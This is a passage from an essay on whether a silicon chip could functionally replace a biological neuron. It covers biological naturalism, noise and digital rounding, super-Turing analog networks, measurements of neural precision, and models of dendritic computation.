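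This is a fair objection to people who cite the story as evidence that silicon could do a neuron's work. It doesn't affect Chalmers's principle, because the principle doesn't depend on which materials can share a brain's organization.

Christian de Weerd observes in a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, that the thought experiment mainly persuades people who already doubt that biology matters. People who think biology matters can deny that the chip is possible.

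### Which details would a chip have to copy?

One reply is to build a better chip. If nitric oxide affects a neuron, the chip could have a sensor for it. If metabolic stress makes a neuron fire, the chip could keep estimating how stressed the neuron it replaced would have been, and fire accordingly. Mitchell Porter made this kind of reply to Parra.

The reply works well for any single detail, but Cao's argument depends on how many details there are and how much they overlap. Seth says a silicon brain would have to detect nitric oxide at an infeasible number of places. Once chips had replaced all the neurons, they could represent the gas with numbers instead of detecting it, but something would then have to calculate how the gas spread. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so nobody could simulate a whole brain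 molecule by molecule. But a chip doesn't need to work at that level if a coarser description gives the same results. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists haven't settled how coarse a description can be, and she cites a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

Another reply is that a biological property may matter only for its effects. De Weerd discusses the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's proposal that consciousness requires warm blood. Humphrey argues that warmth makes nerve signals faster and keeps their speed steady, which certain feedback loops in the brain need. But a machine could have fast, steady signals without being warm-blooded. We can ask of every item on Cao's list whether it, too, matters only for its effects. If a chemical matters only because it makes a neuron fire earlier, for example, a chip can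 fire earlier without the chemical.

Chirimuuta answers that this assumes we can separate the brain's cognitive work from its upkeep. Engineers build this separation into computers, despite its drawbacks, but she sees no reason why evolution would have produced it in brains. ATP is a good example, since it serves as both fuel and signal. But the fact that ATP does both jobs doesn't make both relevant to the mind. A chip with its own power supply doesn't need ATP as fuel, even if it has to respond to ATP as a signal.

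In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Johannes Kleiner argues that many of the properties Seth associates with life seem to be unique to living things only for now. Some analog and brain-inspired chips already use continuous processes and fine timing, and engineers already build robots with bodies that act in the world. If features such as self-maintenance gave organisms an advantage, engineers may want to build them into machines too. Kleiner thinks biological naturalists must therefore either name a definite property, and risk having to count some future machine as alive, or keep switching to properties that machines don't yet have. The first option would help engineers trying to replace neurons, because they would know what to build.

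### Three strengths of the claim

Cao thinks biology matters because of what it does, and that other materials can't do the same. Michael Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that Block thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness that isn't a function. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related distinction between two forms of biological naturalism. In the first, computers can never achieve some broad ability that consciousness requires, such as a sophisticated kind of behaviour or memory. In the second, computers might match a conscious animal in all such abilities and still lack consciousness, because consciousness depends on finer processes in the animal's material.

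Schwitzgebel challenges defenders of the first form to show that consciousness requires some particular ability and that ordinary computers could never realistically have it. Most of the leading scientific candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states or integrating large amounts of information, seem possible for computers in principle. If frogs are conscious, defenders would have to say that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog. Computers still struggle to act in real time in a complicated world, but he sees them improving and knows of no argument that they must always fall short of a frog. Defenders of the second form have to explain why consciousness should depend on details that make no difference to any important psychological ability.

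Cao's argument doesn't fit neatly into either form. She gives reasons to think silicon can't reproduce the brain's detailed organization, but a robot frog wouldn't need that organization to catch flies. To draw a conclusion about consciousness, someone would have to add that the fine details are necessary for some broad ability, or that they matter to consciousness in their own right.

It also matters a great deal how strongly someone denies that a circuit could do a neuron's work. The strongest claim is that the laws of nature allow no other material to do it. This is almost trivially true if "the same work" means a match down to the last molecule. If it means a match within a tolerance set by the neuron's own variability, the claim isn't trivial, and nobody has shown that it is true. Cao's green brain illustrates how it could be true of silicon. She has documented many demands on a replacement,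 but she hasn't proved that no other material could meet them.

A more limited claim is that ordinary digital hardware can't do a neuron's work. Godfrey-Smith and Seth come closest to saying this, although both are mainly concerned with consciousness and allow that more brain-like hardware might succeed. For a single neuron, the claim depends on whether a digital chip could have good enough sensors and chemical outputs and still keep up with neighbouring neurons. If the chip also had to reproduce the waves that Godfrey-Smith emphasizes, it would have to produce real currents as well as calculate them.

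The most modest version of this view is that nobody is likely to build a working replacement from something unlike a neuron in practice. Chirimuuta's argument about resources supports this best for whole brains, where the demands of each chip are multiplied by billions. She says further work is needed to establish whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or a need for resources on a cosmic scale. The argument is much weaker for one neuron, since a laboratory could supply a single replacement with a million times the energy a cell uses.

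## Whether noise removes the difference between continuous and discrete

A chip that stores a neuron's voltage as a binary number has to round it. The voltage in the neuron itself can take any value in a range, but it also fluctuates at random, and many writers think this noise would make the digits lost to rounding useless anyway. If they are right, rounding is no obstacle to replacing a neuron with a digital circuit.

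### Turing's guesses at pi

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that perhaps no machine with discrete states could mimic a brain, because the nervous system is continuous. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

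Turing agreed that the nervous system isn't a discrete-state machine, but replied that a judge who saw only typed answers couldn't take advantage of the difference. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, another continuous machine. If asked for pi (about 3.1416), the analyser would give a slightly wrong answer. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly which answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The judge would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

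Turing's reply depends on the judge seeing only typed answers. A neuron's neighbours receive neurotransmitter, and a timing difference of a few tenths of a millisecond can affect how they respond. His method would work for a replacement neuron only if the cell's own random variation hid the differences between chip and cell.

Chalmers argues that discrete states are enough. He says he could extend his definition of functional organization to continuous states, and even to continuous time, but sees no need to. A discrete simulation can be as accurate as we like, and he finds it implausible that a mental process depends on the tenth decimal place of some quantity in the brain, because background noise would obscure differences that small. The simulation might not do exactly what the brain does on a given occasion, but it would still do something the brain might have done if its noise had been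 slightly different.

A chip could meet this condition on every occasion and still be a bad replacement. If it always rounded the voltage up, each spike might be one the neuron could have fired, but over a day the chip would fire too often. Its behaviour must also match the neuron's in the long run. Turing's computer matches the analyser in this way because it reproduces the whole distribution of the analyser's answers.

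### From noise to a finite number of bits

Eliasmith (2000) goes further in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, concluding that the brain is digital at the level that explains cognition. He uses "digital" to mean discrete, which he defines separately for state and time. A system is discrete in state, relative to some step size, if its value is always a whole number of steps. It is discrete in time, relative to some interval, if we can choose a starting moment so that its state stays constant throughout each interval that follows. Real systems take time to change state and never hit a value exactly, so he allows a small margin in both definitions.

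Eliasmith thinks neurons are fairly obviously discrete in state, because they either fire or don't, with a step of about 70 mV between the two. Time is harder, because the gap between two spikes can have any length. He approaches it through a method that Donald MacKay and McCulloch used in 1952. They wrote a spike train as ones and zeros in slots of time and asked how much information the string could carry. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If p is the chance of a spike in any one slot, the most that each spike can carry on average is

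[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p bits

A neuron that fires ten times a second has a 1 percent chance of firing in any 1 ms slot, which gives about 8.1 bits of information per spike. Slots of 0.01 ms give 14.7 bits, and each further tenfold narrowing adds about 3.3 bits, without limit. If the exact time of a spike mattered, a single spike would therefore carry infinite information.

Noise limits how precisely the timing of spikes can carry information. Eliasmith cites a measurement showing that the time a spike takes to travel 10 cm along an axon varies randomly by a few microseconds. Synapses add more noise, because they sometimes release nothing and because vesicles vary in how much transmitter they hold. He relies most on work by Fred Rieke and colleagues, who found that coding efficiency peaked when they recorded spike times to within 0.4 ms and fell when they recorded them more precisely.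 At that peak, each spike carried about 3 bits, enough to pick out one of eight equally likely alternatives. Eliasmith gives a general range of 3 to 7 bits per spike, or about 300 bits a second, and concludes that the brain operates in discrete time steps of around a millisecond.

Eliasmith's argument assumes that all the information the brain processes passes through spikes before it affects cognition. Graded release makes this doubtful, since a neuron's voltage before a spike can change the spike's effect. Eliasmith answers that noise would limit any voltage signal too. Noise does keep the amount of information finite, but we would then need to know how small a difference in voltage other cells can respond to, and we could no longer describe the signal as a single step of 70 mV.

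He also infers that any system able to transmit information at a similar rate should be able to process information as the brain does. That doesn't follow from the rate alone, because a replacement must also give the right output for each input. Two telephone lines, for example, can carry different conversations at the same number of bits per second.

### Limited precision without separate states

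Even if a neuron has only finitely many distinguishable states, it may not be discrete. Suppose noise shifts a voltage by about 0.5 mV either way. A single reading can't reliably distinguish 10.0 mV from 10.3, or 10.3 from 10.6, but it can usually distinguish 10 from 12. There is no point between 10 and 12 where one state ends and the next begins. Time has no such boundaries either, since a neuron has no clock to mark off Eliasmith's one-millisecond intervals.

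The number of distinguishable states also depends on how many cells we look at. If 100 neurons receive the same signal and their noise is independent, averaging them reduces the noise from 0.5 mV to 0.05 mV. A difference of 0.1 mV, which one reading from one cell would hardly ever reveal, is then twice the size of the noise. But if 100 chips each rounded to the nearest 0.5 mV before adding any noise, 10.0 and 10.1 mV would become the same number in all of them, and averaging could not recover the difference. A chip that replaces a neuron therefore sometimes needs to round to steps smaller than that neuron's noise.

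In *Discreteness and Relevance* (2002), a reply to Roman Poznanski, Eliasmith clarifies that he is making the weaker claim that a discrete description can capture everything relevant about how neurons process information. He denies having said that the process itself is discrete. He compares neurons to the transistors in a digital circuit, whose continuous behaviour engineers can also leave out of their description.

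A chip designer needs only this weaker claim. But the Lewis-Maley sense of "digital" has nothing to do with smoothness, so the claim doesn't show that neurons are digital in that sense, and it doesn't answer Arvan and Maley.

### How many bits a voltage needs

We can estimate how much damage rounding does. Assume that a voltage ranges over 100 mV and that noise gives it a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of 0.5 mV. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so each step is about 0.39 mV. The rounding error can lie anywhere up to half a step either way. An error spread evenly over a step of width s has a standard deviation of s/√12, which here is 0.113 mV. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total is

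√(0.5² + 0.113²) ≈ 0.513 mV

Rounding to 8 bits increases the variation by about 2.5 percent. Rounding to 12 bits, with steps 0.024 mV wide, increases it by about 0.01 percent. To detect the rounding from the variation alone, an experimenter would need about 6,000 independent readings from the chip and as many from the neuron at 8 bits, or about 400 million from each at 12 bits.

This counts only one rounding, but a working chip rounds its voltage at every update. Suppose it runs the integrate-and-fire equation with a time constant of 20 ms and updates every 0.1 ms. The leak should remove about 0.5 percent of the voltage at each update. At 10 mV above rest, that is 0.05 mV, less than half of an 8-bit step, so rounding to the nearest step puts the voltage back where it was and the leak has no effect. If twenty of the 0.5 mV inputs from the earlier example raised the voltage halfway to its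 threshold, it would stay there, and twenty more a minute later would set off a spike. A real neuron would need forty new inputs by then, because the voltage from the first twenty would have leaked away. With 12 bits, the leak works at first but stops when the voltage is still about 2.4 mV above rest.

A designer can avoid this by rounding up or down at random. If the true value lies three tenths of the way from one step to the next, the chip rounds up three times in ten, and the errors average out to zero. But each update then adds a little noise, which builds up until the leak removes it as fast as it arrives. Over many updates, random rounding increases the variation by about 2 percent with 12 bits and by under 0.01 percent with 16 bits.

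Time steps cause errors too. If the chip records the first group of inputs half a millisecond early or late, their remaining effect 10 ms later will be off by about 0.15 mV, which is less than the assumed noise. Updating more often reduces this error, but more rounding errors can then accumulate, so the chip also needs more bits. Digital hardware can do all this without difficulty. It is harder to find equations that describe a real neuron accurately enough.

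### Networks that outdo a Turing machine

Chalmers and Eliasmith treat the extra digits of a continuous quantity as unnecessary for a brain, but some theorists think a continuous system could use them to do things no digital computer can. The usual standard of comparison is the Turing machine, an idealized digital computer with a finite program and unlimited memory. Turing proved that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (1995) and related work, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann argued that an idealized neural network can exceed this limit. She calls such networks analog, meaning that their values are continuous.

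Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, describes a network of units that each have a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' values and the outside inputs, and adds a constant:

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

Here x stands for the units' values and u for the inputs. The weights a and b and the constants c stay fixed, and σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

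*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) summarizes how the network's computing power depends on its weights. With whole-number weights, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. With fractions as weights, it matches a Turing machine, and Siegelmann reports that 886 units are enough for this. If the weights can be any real numbers, the network can do more than a Turing machine.

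The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. Suppose the nth binary digit of one weight is 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. A network that reads these digits one by one can determine whether any given program stops, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. Nobody could calculate the weight, but it is still a real number between 0 and 1. Siegelmann compares such a network to a Turing machine that receives extra bits as advice, with the same advice for all inputs of the same length.

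She anticipates the objection that nobody can build a weight with infinite precision, and replies that the planets move according to the exact value of the gravitational constant whether or not we can measure it. She also points out that a network doesn't need all the digits at once, because the number it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps it has run. But even this precision would be very hard for a cell to achieve. If a network needed one more binary digit at each step and stored its values as voltages over a range of 100 mV, then after 27 steps it would depend on voltage differences smaller than a single ion produces.

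### What noise does to the extra power

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied discrete-time analog systems disturbed by noise at every step. They required only that the system be right more than half the time by some fixed margin. They proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise, if it meets a mild smoothness condition, limits the system to what a finite automaton can recognize, even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights. Their proof also covers networks of spiking neurons whose firing times can take any value. Roughly speaking, noise makes nearby states hard to distinguish, so a bounded range of states can contain only a finite number of groups that lead to reliably different answers.

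If noise can never move a state by more than a small enough distance, a network can still do the job of any given finite automaton with perfect reliability. But Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, occasionally produces a very large disturbance. Maass and Sontag (1998), in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, showed that under Gaussian noise, recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, can't even recognize whether a string of any length began with 0. That task requires remembering one bit until the string ends. If noise had a one in a thousand chance of flipping the bit at each step, the network would be right only about 57 percent of the time after a thousand steps.

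A finite automaton can still be extremely complicated. Any real digital computer is one, because its memory is finite. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer in 1950 had about 2^165,000 possible states. These theorems show that noise removes the ideal network's advantage over digital computers, but not that brains are simple or that a neuron's states are discrete.

Siegelmann accepts that noise can remove the difference but thinks this depends on the type of noise. Her counterexample is a network with fractions as weights and a coin that lands heads with a fixed real-number probability. The network receives only the results of the flips, yet it can compute more than a Turing machine because it can work out the digits of the probability by counting heads. A conference abstract, *Neuron Operations Compatible with the Physics of a Super-Turing Computational Model*, proposes that neurons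 work in this way, since charge and transmitter come in whole units and the randomness comes from nature.

The counting would take too long. Each extra binary digit of the probability needs about four times as many tosses, so twenty digits would need around a trillion. The probability would also have to stay exactly constant, but the chance that a synapse releases transmitter changes with recent activity. *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003) proves that, under very mild conditions, analog systems with continuous noise can compute no more than finite automata.

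In 2005 the philosopher Whit Schonbein used results of this kind to argue against the view that the mind must be a continuous dynamical system because such systems are more powerful than computers. As *The Argument from Noise* (2009) summarizes his case, networks of neurons communicate despite noise, so they can't need all the precision of a real number. The claimed extra power exists only under ideal conditions that no brain meets.

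Schonbein considers the reply that noise is random, so nobody can predict which digits it will spoil, and therefore nobody can divide the network's range into fixed, separate states. He answers that a system won't use information it can't rely on. This is a reasonable answer if the question is what the network can compute. It doesn't establish boundaries between states, but Maass and Orponen's proof doesn't need them. According to Shores (2009), in *Argument from Noise 1 Abstract and Introduction*, Schonbein doesn't infer that cognition works like a conventional computer, because a system can compute without being one. He thinks people who appeal to the extra power of continuous systems have to explain how it could survive in a noisy brain.

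### How precise real neurons are

A chip designer needs to know how much noise neurons have, which theorems about arbitrarily small noise don't establish. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly gave neurons in slices of rat cortex the same input and recorded their spikes. Spike timing was imprecise when the input was constant, but it repeated to within less than a millisecond when the input fluctuated as real synaptic input does.

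The integrate-and-fire equation may explain why. Suppose a constant current would eventually raise the voltage to 21 mV above rest, and the threshold is 20 mV above rest. Close to the threshold, the voltage climbs by 0.05 mV per millisecond, so a disturbance of 0.1 mV can move the spike by about 2 ms. If a burst of inputs drives the voltage up at 5 mV per millisecond, the same disturbance moves the spike by about 0.02 ms. A replacement chip therefore needs to be most accurate when its input is changing fast, so it can't rely on one fixed tolerance for timing.

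Mainen and Sejnowski concluded that the mechanism that generates spikes has little noise of its own, but their experiment didn't include the noise that synapses add in a working brain. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from living rats, in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the cells it contacts, and calculated that this amplification must cause random swings in voltage of about 2.2 to 4.5 mV. They argued that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, since noise on this scale would disrupt a code based on exact timing.

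The two results are compatible because a neuron can respond very reliably to its input and still fire unpredictably if the input is unpredictable. The swings that London and colleagues calculated show that the 0.5 mV assumed in the rounding example was cautious. With noise of 2.2 mV, a single 8-bit rounding adds only about 0.13 percent to the variation.

Graded signals can carry more information than spikes. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Laughlin (1996), in *The rate of information transfer at graded-potential synapses*, recorded from the eye of the blowfly, where light-sensitive cells pass graded signals to the next cells without spikes. They measured rates above 1,500 bits a second, roughly five times Eliasmith's figure for spiking neurons. A chip designed as if the spiking rate were the limit for all neurons would have too little capacity to carry these signals. But even the higher rate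 is very low by engineering standards, since sending an 8-bit number a thousand times a second takes 8,000 bits a second.

Synapses also store information in their strength, which anatomists can estimate from the size of the spine, the small bulge on a dendrite where the synapse sits. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol and colleagues (2015) searched an electron-microscope reconstruction of rat hippocampus for places where one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely synapses record that history. The paired synapses were nearly identical in size. From this small difference and the wide variation across all synapses, they estimated at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits per synapse. In *Synaptic Information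 Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat and colleagues (2024) used a different statistical method and revised the estimate to 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

Synapse sizes vary smoothly, and the figures of 26 and 24 are the numbers of size ranges we can tell apart given the differences within pairs. A chip would need finer steps than these while it was learning. Because single synaptic events are so variable, Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse has to average its activity over several minutes to reach the precision they observed. A chip that stored only 26 levels could lose each small change to rounding before the changes added up, just as the 8-bit chip lost its leak.

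### Chaos

If one extra spike leads to 28 more, and some of those lead to others, a brain's detailed activity will soon be completely different from what it would have been. Turing wrote that the universe as a whole has this kind of sensitivity, and that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought discrete-state machines did not have this sensitivity, because knowing their state reasonably accurately now lets us know it reasonably accurately many steps later.

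This divergence alone doesn't count against a chip, because noise would also separate two copies of the same brain. The more serious worry is that rounding might destroy the chaos. For example, one chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the leading digit. Starting from a typical real number, the values jump irregularly forever. A computer that stores only eight binary digits runs out of them after eight steps and then produces only zeros.

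Poznanski raised a problem of this sort against Eliasmith, citing the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's finding that chaotic models of the brain tend to collapse into repeating or static patterns when a computer runs them in discrete form. Eliasmith replied that Freeman's analysis applied to models without noise, and that Freeman himself said noise makes the problem much less severe. With the doubling rule, for example, if the computer adds a random digit at the end each time it deletes one from the front, the values keep jumping about as irregularly as before. They won't follow the path the original number would have taken, but they will fall in each part of the range just as often.

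### Noise that does some work

Noise can also help a neuron signal differences between inputs too weak to make it fire on their own. Suppose its threshold is 20 mV above rest and its inputs hold it at either 19 or 19.5 mV. Without noise, neither the neuron nor a chip that replaced it would fire at either voltage, so other cells couldn't distinguish the two. With noise of 0.5 mV, the neuron's voltage is above the threshold about 2 percent of the time at 19 mV and 16 percent at 19.5 mV. It therefore fires more often when its input is stronger, and other cells can respond to the difference.

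Schonbein rejects the suggestion that cognition requires noise, on the grounds that we explain what people do without mentioning chance. For example, we explain Bob's trip to the shop by saying that he wants milk and believes the shop has some. But this doesn't show that Bob's neurons could work without noise, because an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires can leave out chance even if his neurons depend on it.

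If neurons do depend on noise, their replacements need it too, and digital hardware can provide it. Turing described digital computers with a random element, and noted that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has one, because choices based on the digits of pi look much the same. The designer has to match how much of the noise is shared between neurons, as well as its size. When 100 neurons have independent noise of 0.5 mV, averaging them reduces it to 0.05 mV. If half of the variance comes from a source they all share, averaging leaves about 0.36 mV. Replacing those neurons with chips that were each just as noisy, but independently, would make the group's average much steadier.

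## How simple a model can reproduce one neuron's firing

A designer who knows how many bits a chip needs must still choose the equations it will run. The integrate-and-fire equation tracks only the voltage and adds every input directly to it. But a neuron in the cortex receives inputs at thousands of synapses, scattered over dendrites that have their own voltage-sensitive channels. A chip that only has to match the neuron's spikes can omit any detail that doesn't affect them. Researchers have therefore looked for the simplest model that fires at the right times, and their models range from a few equations to a network with about ten million adjustable parameters.

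### What dendrites do besides adding

Many excitatory synapses in the cortex have two kinds of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors open whenever glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors pass little current at the resting voltage, because magnesium ions block their pores, but they unblock as the voltage rises. In their simulations of human neurons, Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a formula for the unblocked fraction G at a membrane voltage of V millivolts:

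G = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

G is about 0.016 at −70 mV and about 0.14 at −40 mV, nearly nine times as much. Less voltage drives ions through the channel at −40 mV, but the current is still about five times as large. An input's effect therefore depends on how nearby synapses have just changed the voltage. When several synapses close together on one branch are active, each helps to unblock the others' channels, and the branch can produce a local spike.

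*Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed recordings from a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex. Experimenters had released glutamate up to seven times on a single branch, 1 ms apart, and the voltage at the cell body rose by more than the sum of the separate responses. Some pyramidal cells also produce long calcium spikes high up in their dendrites, and spikes that start at the axon travel back into the dendrites and affect activity there. The review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* therefore treats the spike at the axon as the last in a series of nonlinear steps.

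Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from the dendrites of human pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex and found unusual calcium spikes. These spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. In Li and colleagues' version of the calcium current, a spike that starts 10 mV above the threshold gets 43 percent of the current of one that starts at the threshold.

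A dendrite like this could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a logical operation called "exclusive or" (XOR). A neuron that only adds its inputs can't do this. Suppose it fires when its total reaches a positive threshold θ, and the inputs contribute a and b. To fire for either input alone, a and b must each be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, so the neuron also fires for both. People had generally thought that XOR needed a network with more than one layer.

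The recordings show the graded calcium spikes, but the XOR response came from a computer model that Gidon et al. based on those recordings. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, the model's apical dendrites (which extend towards the brain's surface) performed XOR, while the cell body fired if at least one input was present.

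Li and colleagues tested whether the response would persist with more realistic input. They simulated human cells with two groups of synapses, each synapse active at random times. Either group alone made the cell fire, but both together held the dendrites at a high voltage that prevented new spikes from starting. This plateau spread to the cell body and stopped it from firing. In each of the conditions they repeated, the pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs. It did not appear when all the synapses in a group fired at the same instant, because the voltage then fell too soon. They say that experiments on real neurons still have to confirm the full response.

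If they are right, a chip that only adds its inputs would fire in some cases where the neuron would not. Testing the chip with only simultaneous inputs would not reveal the difference.

### Predicting a real cell's spikes

The most direct way to test a model against a real neuron is to inject a varying current into the cell body and see whether the model predicts the spikes. The International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility ran a competition like this in 2009, and Gerstner and Naud reported the results. *A stimulus-dependent spike threshold is an optimal neural coder* describes one of the competition's four challenges. The organizers used pyramidal cells from layer 5, a deep layer of rat cortex. They injected the same 60 seconds of current 13 times. Entrants received the current and the first 39 seconds of each response, and the organizers kept the other 21 seconds for scoring.

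*Parameter Estimation of Two Spiking Neuron Models With Meta-Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* describes later work on these recordings that scored models by the coincidence factor, usually defined as

Γ = [C − 2νΔN] / [½(N + M)] × 1 / (1 − 2νΔ)

Here N is the number of spikes from the cell, M is the number from the model, and C is the number that coincide to within a time Δ. The model's firing rate is ν, and 2νΔN is the number of coincidences we would expect by chance. Suppose the cell and the model each fire 100 times in ten seconds, and 80 of the spikes coincide to within 4 ms. We would expect eight by chance, so Γ is 0.72/0.92, or about 0.78. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that fired at random would score about 0. The cell would score less than 1 against its own earlier response, which is why the organizers needed repeats.

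*Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models* later reported fits to ten layer 5 cells with a generalized integrate-and-fire model, in which each spike affects the current and the threshold for a while afterwards. The model scored 0.79 at a precision of 4 ms, on a scale that allows for the cell's own variability and where 1 is a perfect match. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* describes a version whose threshold also depends on the recent voltage. On six cells, this version scored 0.83 and the older one scored 0.76.

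Those scores came from models fitted to one recording and tested on another with a similar current. When the experimenters fitted the models to a different set of currents and repeated the test on the same neurons, the newer version's score fell to 0.75 and the older one's to 0.49. The older model's fitted parameters worked much less well for currents other than those used to fit them.

A few equations can predict a good share of a real neuron's spikes to within a few milliseconds when the current enters at the cell body. But that current bypasses the dendrites. A replacement for the whole neuron must also compute, from the activity of thousands of synapses, the current the dendrites would deliver.

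### Copying a simulated cell

To fit a model to that larger task, researchers need a record of every input and the resulting spikes. Ujfalussy and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody could yet collect such data from a living brain. Researchers usually use a detailed computer simulation instead, which divides the cell into many small compartments and calculates the currents in each. A simpler model then has to reproduce the simulation's output.

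The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that in 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel needed a two-layer network to predict the average firing rate of a simulated pyramidal cell. Units in the hidden layer represented the dendrites, and each passed its summed input through an S-shaped curve. An output unit represented the cell body and its threshold. Because the network predicted an average rate, the result provides little information about the timing of single spikes.

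Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, took on the harder task of predicting the milliseconds in which the cell would fire. They started with a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, given the last 80 ms of input, copied it very well. The network's learned weights were exponentially smaller for older inputs, and the membrane's time constant could be read from them.

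They then simulated a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat, including its NMDA receptors and calcium spikes. Simpler networks failed to reproduce the cell's activity, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. This kind of network slides learned filters along the history of the input. It explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is the chance that the network gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to a randomly chosen one in which it didn't.

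An AUC this close to 1 is less impressive than it sounds, because spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, there are 999 milliseconds without a spike for each one with a spike, and a network with an AUC of 0.9911 ranks about nine of them, on average, above the one with the spike. Some of the nine may be right next to the spike, where a mistake is harmless, but at others the network could be predicting spikes that the cell never fired.

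The 2021 journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, reports that a network needs five to eight layers to reproduce the simulated cell's firing. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors but kept its shape and other channels, one hidden layer was enough. Most of the layers were therefore needed to reproduce the way neighbouring synapses unblock one another's receptors.

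This result led some people to describe a cortical neuron as a deep network, but the number of layers depends on the kind of model used as well as on the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023) points out that the fit was already close to its best with four layers. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that a convolutional network is simply an awkward way to describe a cell. Such a network has no memory of its own, so it must work out the cell's present state from scratch at every step.

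The ELM neuron has around 20 memory units, each of which decays on its own timescale, as the voltage does in the integrate-and-fire equation. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the inputs and the units' current values to calculate what to add to each unit. On the same simulated cell, the ELM neuron reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, while the convolutional network had needed around ten million.

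A variant that adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before combining the totals nonlinearly scored 0.9915 with just 5,329 parameters. This suggests that summation within a branch is close to linear and that most of the nonlinearity arises when signals from different branches combine. But the variant depends on grouping neighbouring synapses, and the fit got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored that arrangement.

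The plain integrate-and-fire model, fitted to the same cell, had an AUC of 0.9117. In a cell firing once a second, it would rate about 88 empty milliseconds as more likely to contain a spike than the millisecond with the real one, compared with eight or nine for the better models. A chip running this equation would therefore be a poor substitute for the simulated cell. A chip with a few thousand parameters would do much better and still need very little memory by engineering standards.

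How many parts a model needs also depends on the score we require. Spieler and colleagues considered 0.991 good enough, a threshold they took from the earlier work. The branched variant scored 0.9913 with 15 memory units and 0.989 with ten, just below the threshold. Nobody has shown that the difference between those two scores would affect a neighbouring neuron.

### Why a nearly linear model can still do well

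Ujfalussy and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They simulated a pyramidal cell from the upper layers of the visual cortex, with more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, and adjusted the input until the voltage in the dendrites resembled recordings from living animals. A model that only added up the inputs, each with its own rise and decay, explained about 90 percent of the variance in the cell body's voltage. When a single nonlinear curve was applied to the total, the best-fitting curve amplified large sums somewhat. Splitting the dendrites into 23 separate nonlinear units raised the explained variance only to 91.5 percent.

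In the same exercise with other cells, plain addition explained 95 percent for a granule cell, a small neuron in the cerebellum. For a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, one nonlinearity for the whole cell explained more than 90 percent, and five units in two layers explained more than 95 percent.

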